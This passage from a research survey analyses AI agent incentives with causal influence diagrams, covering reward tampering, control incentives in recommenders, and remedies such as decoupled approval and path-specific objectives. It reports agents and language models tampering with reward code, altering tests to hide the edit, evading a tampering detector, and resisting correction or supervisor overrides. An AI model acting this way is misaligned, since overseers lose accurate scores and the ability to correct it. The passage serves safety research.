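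Every variable in the recommender's diagram other than the decision has value of control, including users' original opinions, which the recommender cannot change. If it could make all its users extreme from the start, it would earn 0.9 clicks per user instead of 0.755. Value of control therefore overstates the recommender's incentives. Carey and colleagues criticised the 2019 definitions for the same overstatement in the case of the chess program that would gain from its opponent's resignation.

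### Instrumental control incentives

The instrumental control incentive restricts value of control to what the agent's decision can reach. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy and has made certain observations. Now imagine that X takes the value it would have had under some particular decision d, while the agent's actual decision continues to affect everything else as before. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for all optimal policies, expected utility in this imagined situation differs from expected utility in the real one:

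E[utility, with X as decision d would make it | observations] ≠ E[utility | observations]

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by giving the agent two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to utility. Statisticians call this kind of effect through X a natural indirect effect and use it, for instance, to estimate how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure.

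When the model classifies a user as extreme, the recommender shows extreme posts and expected clicks are 0.83. Suppose it still showed extreme posts, but users' opinions stayed as moderate posts would have left them. Nobody would convert, 80 percent of these users would be extreme, and expected clicks would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The recommender gains the other 0.07 by changing people's opinions rather than by giving them what they already like.

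Instrumental control incentives have the simplest of the four tests. A diagram admits one on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because the decision must be able to affect X, and X must be able to affect utility. It is sufficient because each variable on the path could copy the one before it, which would carry the decision unchanged through X to utility. The test doesn't need the minimal reduction, which removes only arrows into the decision, because a path that leaves the decision can never return to it.

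Incentives can be read from a diagram only if its arrows are causal. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* describes two diagrams that fit the same statistics under every policy, though X affects utility in only one of them. Only that diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X, so data on how the agent's choices and results correlate could not alone reveal the incentive.

The table gives all four results for the illustration in clicks per user. The instrumental control figures apply to users classified as extreme and compare extreme posts with the moderate alternative.

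| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | 0.095 | Yes | 0.145 | No |
| Model's classification | 0.03 | Yes | 0.095 | No |
| Influenced opinion | Undefined | No | 0.145 | Yes (0.07) |
| Clicks | Undefined | No | 0.245 | Yes (0.51) |

The figure 0.095 appears twice because making the classification perfectly accurate would amount to seeing original opinions.

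*Agent Incentives* proposes removing the recommender's incentive to change users' opinions by basing its utility on predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions would come from a separately trained model of users' original preferences. The recommender's decision would still affect opinions, but opinions would no longer affect its utility. The predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts on a user, which the designers could try to ensure by training the model on posts offered one at a time. Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Later research on path-specific objectives develops this approach further.

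In the illustration, however, the redesign would not change the recommender's choices, because matching posts to the classification also maximises the clicks predicted from users' original opinions. With either design, 10 percent of all users are moderates whom the model has misclassified and who see extreme posts, and half of them convert. The redesigned recommender has no incentive to convert them, but it still does so as a side effect.

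The redesign matters if extreme posts are more persuasive. If these posts converted moderates with probability 0.7, the original recommender would show them to everyone and convert 35 percent of all users. The redesigned one would still match posts to the classification and convert 7 percent.

### More than one decision

Many systems make a series of decisions, and the value of a piece of information at one step can depend on what the agent does at another. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision results to such systems. An analyst can hold every decision but one fixed, which is unrealistic if the agent would adapt its other decisions. Or the analyst can treat the whole policy as one decision, but then can't tell which individual decision an incentive belongs to.

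In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt give a complete test for the value of observing a chance variable in a soluble diagram. A diagram is soluble, roughly speaking, if the agent can work out its decisions one at a time, starting from the last, because it remembers enough of what came before. The proof again constructs a model in which the agent needs the observation. The observed variable, X, is a random bit, and the agent's task at the decision in question is to output that bit. They show that a policy is optimal if and only if it performs this task, which it cannot do without observing X.

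The general case remains unsolved. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) considers diagrams that are not soluble and shows that in many cases where the strongest existing test fails to prove an observation useless, the observation can be useful. This suggests that the test misses fewer useless observations than one might have feared, but Carey calls the result only a step toward a complete criterion.

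The tests only require searching a graph for paths, so a computer can run them. In 2021 James Fox and others in the group released PyCID, an open-source Python package for building and analysing causal influence diagrams.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, answered a reader's question about this research in a 2021 online Q&A. He thought the analysis was worth applying to reinforcement learning systems before deployment, and useful for getting researchers to think formally about incentives. But he doubted that the framework could replace or add much to other safety work. He warned that he did not know the research well.

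His most basic objection was that most of the systems people want to deploy will have problematic control incentives. An assistant rewarded for satisfying its user will have an incentive to control the user's state of mind, because there is a path from its decision through the user to its reward. Cutting that path could make the assistant useless. Because nearly every useful system would have such an incentive, checking for one can't separate the safe systems from the dangerous ones.

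Carey strongly agreed that nobody could remove control incentives on all variables. He hoped only to prove, for particular variables such as a shutdown button or a person's values, either how to remove the incentive or that removing it was impossible under realistic assumptions. He argued that a proof of impossibility would also be useful, since it could justify putting resources into approaches that rely on learning. This is a reasonable answer, but it turns a general method for screening systems into a series of separate research problems.

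Christiano also argued that a yes-or-no answer gives too little information. If nearly every system has bad incentives, he argued, people need to know in detail what those incentives are and how agents respond to them, and once they know that, they may not need a general framework. The recommender example supports his argument. Raising the probability that extreme posts convert moderates from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves the diagram unchanged, so all four graphical tests give the same answers, but the share of users the recommender converts rises from 5 percent to 35 percent. Carey agreed on this point too, and said the group had privately discussed more specific quantities, such as whether a particular decision would cause a particular outcome.

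Finally, Christiano thought that the formalism misses too many incentives for anyone to rely on it as an assurance of safety. He imagined one agent that predicts the world and another that acts to get favourable predictions from the first. Together they may have an incentive to manipulate the world that is hard to attribute to either one. Carey replied that diagrams with several agents would cover this case, though the group was still working out the details. He also pointed out another gap, which is that an agent may have an incentive to influence a variable that does not affect its reward. The group had begun to study these "side-effect incentives" but had not decided how dangerous they were.

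Everitt, Fox and colleagues later described a standard machine learning design that closely resembles Christiano's example. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions to get high scores from the critic, which estimates the actual reward. The actor behaves as if its goal were to control its environment and gain more reward, but it does not meet the single-decision definition of an instrumental control incentive. Anyone who applied the 2021 test to the actor alone would wrongly conclude that the actor had no incentive to control its environment.

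Carey said he basically agreed with Christiano about the facts and differed only in how he interpreted them. This conceded a good deal, because if side effects and interactions between agents can escape the test, the absence of an incentive does not show that a system is safe. And if almost every useful system has some control incentive, finding one is no reason to reject a system. That left a way to reason about one chosen variable at a time and a promise of better tools. Carey also admitted that the group had done little work on safety problems in the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's doctorates.

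The group partly kept that promise. Carey's thesis defines "impact incentives", which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence serves its goal or is a side effect. The definition is meant for cases like the redesigned recommender, which converts users without gaining by it. The thesis also covers the shutdown button, one of the variables he had named to Christiano, and gives conditions that guarantee an AI system will not harm its overseer. The system must be obedient and cautious, and the overseer must be vigilant. Carey states, though, that the thesis contains no experiments on AI systems. When Everitt, Fox and colleagues restated the theory, it still could not measure the strength of an incentive. They list its yes-or-no answer as a limitation and leave the degree of an agent's influence to future work.

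Everitt later defended the research on different grounds. In an online comment he wrote that its main value was "conceptual clarification", because influence, incentives and agency all depend on the idea of causation, and that it hardly mattered whether practical algorithms for causal inference existed. The four definitions meet that standard because they distinguish what would benefit a chess program from what it can bring about, and unfairness that is possible from unfairness that helps a system meet its objective. But Christiano had asked whether the analysis could help people decide which systems to deploy, and clearer concepts answer only part of that question. Two recommenders with identical diagrams can treat their users very differently, and telling them apart requires measuring how persuasive the posts are.

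## When does an agent gain by tampering with its reward?

An agent gains by tampering with its reward when it can influence the process that issues the reward and doing so yields more reward than doing the task. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the example of a board-game program that interferes with the sensor counting its score. They thought this kind of misbehaviour would be particularly hard to avoid.

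Five years later, in their paper on reward tampering, Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna used causal influence diagrams to work out which agent designs have an incentive to tamper with their reward. They distinguished the reward an agent observes from the intended reward, which reflects how well the agent has done what its designers wanted. An agent can make the two differ by changing the program that computes its reward, corrupting the feedback people use to train that program, or corrupting the program's inputs.

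Tampering is narrower than exploiting a badly written rule. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each gram of dirt it picks up could exploit the rule by emptying its bin on the floor and starting again. It would be tampering if it altered the scale that weighs the dirt. The 2021 paper deals only with tampering, and its remedies don't settle how to write a good reward function.

### The paths that make tampering pay

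In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. Two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object in the goal area adds or subtracts a point. Both start out reversed, so rocks earn points and diamonds lose them. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both settings. But the settings are also squares on the grid, and the agent can flip either one by stepping on it.

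An agent that maximises observed reward will get both settings to +1 and then collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would observe a reward of 3 at every time step, while the intended reward would be −1.

The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path decision → state of the world → reward. Each kind of tampering uses another path:

- changing the reward function: decision → reward function → reward;
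- corrupting the feedback: decision → feedback → reward function → reward;
- corrupting the inputs: decision → observation process → observation → reward.

A bug in some versions of the video game Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent can also corrupt the feedback that shapes its reward function, for example by forging its manufacturer's wireless updates or, in a grid environment, by walking around the user to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues class this as reward function tampering because corrupted feedback also leaves the agent with the wrong reward function. Drawing feedback separately in the causal diagram shows that the agent's influence on its reward function may pass through a person.

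Their example of input tampering is a self-driving car that finds a fault in its satellite receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. This partly blinds the agent if it also uses that camera to find its way, but it loses nothing if the reward function has a separate camera.

These paths pass the test for an instrumental control incentive, so the agent may gain by tampering, though an agent that already received the maximum reward in every state would have no reason to do it. To apply the diagrams, Everitt and colleagues need the designers to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and what they expected to stay fixed. Without that information, they can't distinguish tampering from an ordinary move between squares in the grid.

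### Optimising the current reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first remedy in 2007, for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts where a plan would lead and scores the prediction with its current reward function, even for later times when that function may have changed. If S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t is the reward function at that time, an ordinary agent at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over later times, whereas Schmidhuber's agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). An agent that now loses a point for each diamond scores all future diamonds by the same rule, so it no longer gains by flipping the diamond setting. Scoring this way removes the arrow from later reward functions to reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter argue in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that with a clear principle of this sort, people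 don't have to guess which agents are safe.

The remedy leaves another path open, through the agent's own later decisions: decision → later reward function → later decision → state → reward. If the user corrects the settings, the agent will start gathering diamonds, which is bad by its present rule. An agent that foresees this will avoid the user and gather rocks. It no longer has an incentive to inflate its reward, but it now has one to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "TI-considering" because it takes account of time inconsistency, the conflict between its present and later aims.

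A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later decisions, although it will actually follow whichever function it has by then. This removes the second path, so the agent has no reason to avoid the user or flip the settings. In the grid, it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. The idea comes from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, so this remedy draws partly on the earlier collaboration between DeepMind and FHI.

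Because it is indifferent, the TI-ignoring agent won't protect its reward function from accidents or prepare for a predictable correction. It may push rocks into the goal area for a while and then have to drag them out again. The choice between the two designs depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes or about losing the ability to make deliberate ones. They may also make the choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, while some variants of another called SARSA may produce TI-considering ones.

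Both designs assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through what the agent does. They also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent will have later. The result for TI-considering agents also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. These assumptions can easily fail. If other agents could read an agent's reward function, for example, the agent might gain by rewriting it to convince them that it would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues concede that the assumptions won't fully hold in many settings, but argue that knowing them lets designers judge each case.

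### Learning a reward the agent cannot influence

An agent can instead treat the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Corrupting the feedback would change what the agent believes about its reward, but not the reward itself, so this design removes the path from feedback to reward. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as it can to find out what to collect.

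One path through the feedback remains: decision → feedback → later decision → state → reward. Under assumptions like those for the first remedy, the agent can gain through this path only by making the feedback more informative. Designers usually want more informative feedback, but the agent might get it by forcibly interrogating the user.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent never observes the intended reward. It has to infer that reward from a prior and a rule linking the user's behaviour to the user's wishes, and no data inside the model can show that the rule is wrong. Designers might assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but feedback that the agent has corrupted may not fit that assumption. The agent will also ignore a correction that it judges uninformative. This is harmless if the user is mistaken, but if the designers chose the wrong rule, the agent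 may dismiss a correction it should have obeyed. Carey examined this kind of failure in his 2018 paper on incorrigibility.

Another version does not require specifying the rule. The agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function. Interfering with the user in reality cannot change what would have happened under that policy, which again cuts the path. This works only if the agent can learn how users update reward functions, and if users behave the same way in the real and imagined cases.

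This version can also resist correction. Suppose a user sees a household robot reaching past a vase and, for the first time, tells it to be careful with vases. If the robot had stayed by the door, the user would never have mentioned vases, so the robot has no reason to follow the instruction. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this remedy with the first one by making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to its own learning process. Users could then switch off the learning if it caused trouble, and the agent would have no incentive to stop them.

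### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

The remedies so far don't stop an agent from sticking pictures to its lens. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it currently observes. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures of diamonds still has to predict what it would see if it removed them, so it should still believe that the goal area is empty. This removes the arrow from observations to reward, so observations matter only because they inform the agent's beliefs.

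The reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the agent from one model to the other without changing the reward function, the agent would start pursuing the opposite outcome. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an incentive to preserve its predictive model and resist improvements to it. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive, provided the model is private and the reward function stays fixed, but it could still look for beliefs that the reward function misinterprets. Observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task, or the agent has no reason to form beliefs about it.

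Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, the designer can write a reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid with the camera, the policy would be to take one step up, move right and then stop. The solution is sound but nearly useless, because anyone who could write this reward function could program the policy directly.

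For each kind of tampering, at least one design removes the incentive, and many of the designs can be combined. People would still have to check certain conditions in a real system, such as whether its reward function is private or its beliefs are legible, and the 2021 paper contains no experiments that check them.

### DeepMind's experiments of 2020

DeepMind researchers had already published two experimental papers on tampering in November 2020. Ramana Kumar, Jonathan Uesato, Richard Ngo, Everitt, Krakovna and Legg wrote both. The papers list only DeepMind as an affiliation, so neither had an FHI author.

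*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples. Most such simulations deliver the reward through a channel the agent cannot tamper with. *REALab* instead stores the reward in the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push, carry or throw them. Moving one block corrupts the reward only until the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading as well.

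An agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations gathered apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent chose each action to maximise a score for that action, without looking further ahead. It collected apples as intended until it came close to a block, then picked the block up. Kumar and colleagues reported these results without statistics. They said they had no principled way to distinguish deliberate tampering from careless damage, and recommended comparing each agent's corruption and performance with those of a baseline agent.

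The second paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), tested a remedy called decoupled approval, which replaces rewards with a supervisor's approval of single actions. The supervisor is supposed to consider an action's long-term consequences, so the agent can simply choose the action with the highest approval. DeepMind researchers later developed this combination of short-sighted optimisation and far-sighted approval into a method called MONA. Decoupled approval also has the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

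An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor gives 1 point for working and none for tampering, but tampering adds 10 points to the next score. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of what it has just done, the extra 10 points arrive half the time whichever action it asks about. Questions about working then score 6 on average and questions about tampering score 5, so working still scores higher, as the supervisor intended.

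Uesato and colleagues proved that this holds in general if tampering adds the same amount to the score for every question. They then trained agents in a room where small apples were worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 but ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
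|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the baseline, since that agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks and presumably disturbed them by accident. The better of the two decoupled agents tampered no more often than the baseline agent. Most of the reduction in tampering compared with ordinary rewards came from short-sighted approval, and decoupling removed much of the tampering that remained.

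The result for the penalty is the most worrying. The tampering detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before, so an early check would have suggested that the penalty worked. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to turn between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

These experiments are six years old and were run under favorable conditions. The "supervisor" was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise. Each agent's average comes from two training runs. Uesato and colleagues also doubted that their main assumption would hold in many real settings, or even in their own simulation. The assumption fails if an action can raise the score given to that same action, as when an assistant persuades its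 user that persuasion is helpful.

Uesato and colleagues also identified a limit of causal influence diagrams. An analyst must know what the agent maximises before drawing one, but two learning algorithms given the same feedback can learn different behaviour. Leaving one statistical correction out of the decoupled Q-learning agent raised its tampering from 12 to 19 percent of episodes. The researchers therefore defined incentives by what an algorithm reinforces at each step and what it converges to, without assuming that the agent has a goal.

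### Would an advanced agent always intervene?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, came to a much bleaker conclusion about agents that have to work out their goal from their rewards. In a version of their example from Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a box displays 1 when an agent has correctly guessed a person's mood and 0 when it has not, and a camera reads the display. The agent could conclude that its goal is to make the box display 1 or to make the camera read a 1, since everything it has observed fits both. It can test the second idea by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The argument that this ambiguity leads to intervention rests on six assumptions, each of which can be disputed.

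1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does. The environment includes the source of its rewards, so it will think of the camera. Critics reply that an agent can understand where reward comes from without pursuing it.
2. The agent will understand the costs and benefits of learning more, and will act rationally on that understanding. A designer could try to make it too risk-averse to experiment, but Cohen and colleagues have concerns about this approach.
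3. The agent has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis. A designer could try to supply one. An agent that scores its plans with a reward function it can inspect doesn't have to guess that function from past rewards, although someone must still protect the function's inputs.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true. Holding up a card for a moment would sacrifice only a moment's reward. But an agent that values only immediate approval may still decline, since it cares nothing for the later rewards that the test could unlock.
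5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Towards AI notes that this fails for simple systems with few available actions, but that internet access could give an advanced system many complex ones. Isolating the reward process is the obvious reply, though Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to work against ever more capable agents.
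6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal opponent if the game is winnable. Here the opponents are the people who guard its reward. They might have capable AI systems on their side, and good enough security might make the game unwinnable.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to intervene, and the last two give it the ability. For the result to be catastrophic, the agent must also keep using resources to make its reward more secure after it has secured it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes how such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. This depends on the agent always finding a little more security worth the effort, and on nobody having limited how far ahead it plans.

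Cohen later assigned probabilities to the argument in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He listed ways humanity might survive, gave each what he considered an optimistic probability, and added them up to at most 61 percent, leaving at least 39 percent for catastrophe. Effective laws contributed 20 of the 61 points. He gave 10 percent to the possibility that every dangerously capable agent built by incautious developers would violate at least one of the six assumptions. The method counts every future missing from his list as a catastrophe, so the total depends on how complete the list is.

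Cohen's essay criticizes other safety proposals but exempts short-sighted agents and agents that stay close to imitating people. This roughly fits the 2020 experiments, in which short-sighted approval reduced tampering the most. Cohen and others took the argument into policy in 2024 with an article in *Science*. According to the blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), the article argues for banning certain uses of AI and focuses particularly on agents that learn from rewards.

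The 2022 paper is only loosely a joint product of Oxford and DeepMind. Cohen and Osborne were at Oxford. Only Hutter also worked on the reward tampering paper, and his DeepMind affiliation on that paper is not evidence that the company took part in the 2022 one.

### What language models have done

The agents in these arguments were either hypothetical or confined to simulated rooms. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for reward tampering in a language model. They trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested it on a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might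 have exposed the edit. A model without this training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

A rate of 0.14 percent is low, and the researchers had chosen the training tasks to encourage misbehaviour. But no one had rewarded the model for editing its reward code, so the experiment shows that a model that learns to game its tasks can occasionally go on to tamper with its reward. The edit follows the first path in the diagrams, from the decision through the reward function to reward.

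Later studies mostly measure the broader category of reward hacking, which includes gaming. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on a benchmark of tasks with software tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The difference fits the idea that training on rewards encourages exploitation, but it comes from a single pair of models, which DeepSeek has since replaced. The survey warns against pooling rates from different benchmarks or using them to infer that larger models hack more.

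The survey also describes cases that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, found in research engineering tasks. The models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the evaluation's timer. Only some of this is tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. A model that writes code just to pass the visible tests is gaming a weak reward function, while one that alters the timer to make a slow program look fast is corrupting an input. Securing the scoring code would help with the second problem but not the first, so a single rate for both is a poor guide to what developers should fix.

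Cheating is also hard to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which tests agents on programming tasks, calls current methods underdeveloped because they often rely on another language model to read an agent's reasoning afterwards and judge whether it cheated. In an audit for *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the combined verdict of two model judges matched human annotators on 92 percent of examples. But if judges were wrong 8 percent of the time when looking for behaviour that occurs in 0.6 percent of runs, most of the cases they flagged could be false alarms.

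In August 2026, METR reported that agents that had broken into an outside company's systems during an evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked. A system that pursues reward would probably study the scorer, but a system might also do so to find out what its task is.

### If reward is not the system's goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a trained system usually does not pursue reward. In training, reward strengthens whatever processes in the system led to it. The system ends up with the habits and aims that happened to earn reward, and these need not include a desire for reward. Similarly, a monk may know that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because it would change what he cares about.

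Cohen argues in his essay that an agent must be able to pursue reward deliberately to perform well in a wide range of settings. Suppose somebody keeps giving an agent new video games and lets it play each one 50 times. To do well, it must use the early rounds to find out what earns reward and then do more of that. Having found that this works, it will consider doing it elsewhere. Cohen also rejects the comparison with people, who do not devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems. He attributes this to innate drives, which an artificial agent that learned only from rewards would lack.

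Cohen's example shows that a capable agent must be able to use reward as evidence of what counts as success, but not that the agent would value a forged reward. A keen player can study how a game awards points without wanting to edit the file that stores the score. An agent that wants points and one that wants to win fairly may behave identically until they have a chance to cheat.

In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues analysed what the training process rewards and left aside what goals a trained system acquires. Their diagrams assume that observed reward is the utility node, so the prediction that a system will seek out new ways of tampering holds only if the system maximises reward. Denison's experiment suggests that training can move a model slightly towards maximising reward.

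Even without that assumption, if a system comes across a form of tampering during training and the tampering raises its measured reward, training will make the behaviour more common, whatever the system's aims. Uesato and colleagues defined incentives in terms of what an algorithm reinforces, which covers this case. Their definition also implies that developers should prevent tampering from succeeding during training, instead of relying on penalties that a system can learn to evade.

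The other prediction concerns resistance to correction. A system with any lasting aims may gain by controlling the process that could change them. Turner's post quotes Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want to control its reward button for this reason, even if it did not care about the reward. A TI-considering agent avoids the user because of this same path through later decisions. The path exists whether the agent values reward, rocks or diamonds, as long as it plans far enough ahead to foresee the change to its aims.

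Researchers need tests that distinguish systems that pursue reward from systems that pursue what usually comes with it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) takes up this problem using models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had built to exhibit reward hacking.

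## Can an agent be trained not to use certain means?

Several remedies for reward tampering leave the agent able to affect its reward function or its user, but ensure that doing so no longer raises its score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They show that its special cases include decoupled approval, the recommender redesign from *Agent Incentives*, and scoring plans by the current reward function.

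The method is meant for parts of an agent's environment where designers can't say what a good outcome would be. Most people would not want to specify which political opinions a recommender should give its users, but they may still insist that it not change opinions to get clicks. Farquhar and his co-authors call such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

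### Scoring only some of an action's effects

A path-specific objective counts an action's effects along some causal paths and ignores the rest. To train an agent on one, the designer picks out the delicate variable Z and a harmless default action. A simulation then predicts what Z would have been under the default. The agent's score for any action a is the utility it would get if it took a while Z stayed as the default would have left it:

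score(a) = E[utility under a, with Z as the default action would make it]

The training target here is the nested counterfactual that defined the instrumental control incentive. The predicted value of Z must not depend on anything the agent's action affects. If that condition holds, no path runs from the decision through Z to the score, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on Z.

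Suppose extreme posts in the recommender example convert moderate users with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The default is to show moderate posts, which change nobody's opinion. The table gives expected clicks per user, both with the opinions users actually end up with and with the opinions they would have had if shown moderate posts.

| Model's label for the user | Posts shown | Actual clicks | Clicks with opinions held fixed |
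|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Moderate | Extreme | 0.788 | 0.34 |
| Extreme | Moderate | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Extreme | Extreme | 0.872 | 0.76 |

An ordinary agent maximises actual clicks, so it shows everyone extreme posts. It averages 0.83 clicks and converts 40 percent of all users. An agent trained on the last column shows moderate posts to users labelled moderate and averages 0.776 actual clicks.

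The second agent still shows extreme posts to users labelled extreme. A fifth of these users are really moderates, and 80 percent of those moderates convert, so the agent accidentally converts 16 percent of the group, or 8 percent of all users. As with the earlier redesign, removing the incentive reduces conversions but does not eliminate them. In this case, they fall by four-fifths.

In this example, the default leaves opinions unchanged. But opinions usually drift anyway, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate how they would have changed. The most principled is to simulate a whole trusted policy. A designer who can't do that can write a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freeze it at its present value.

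In the smallest experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and an ordinary agent barges them into the river. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long way, because the short way would earn it nothing. But if the person falls in for some other reason, this agent will take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes barged the person in by accident and then used the clear path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They regard being able to use a path once it is clear as desirable in many cases, though one might also want the agent to help the person out of the river.

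They then tried the method on an existing simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, and training took less than 15 percent longer. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which strengthens their interest whether or not the recommender gains by it.

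Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variable to be "stable", meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to do much harm by accident. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hold on to them under pressure from many sides. They note that earlier proposals relied on stability implicitly, but they know of no way to prove it, and their own simulation does not meet the condition.

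The method also requires extensive causal knowledge. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise. A user's loyalty, for example, may affect later clicks both directly and through later opinions. Counting only one route would require loyalty to have two different values at once. A simulator can compute this, but the result is only as good as the simulator's assumptions. Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

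### When a supervisor overrides the agent

Designers can also remove an incentive unintentionally through their choice of learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action is not always the one carried out. A supervisor may step in, a safety filter may block the action, or the agent's motors may be damaged.

An agent that gains by avoiding overrides could do so in two ways. It could steer towards situations where overrides are rarer, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Or it could adjust its policy so that the supervisor has no cause to intervene, for instance by looking harmless under inspection. Whether training rewards either depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of what comes next:

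- Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action at the next step, and that nobody will override it.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent will take whatever action its own policy picks next, again without an override.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually carried out next, so it learns about future overrides but ignores any override of the present action.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they take account of every override.

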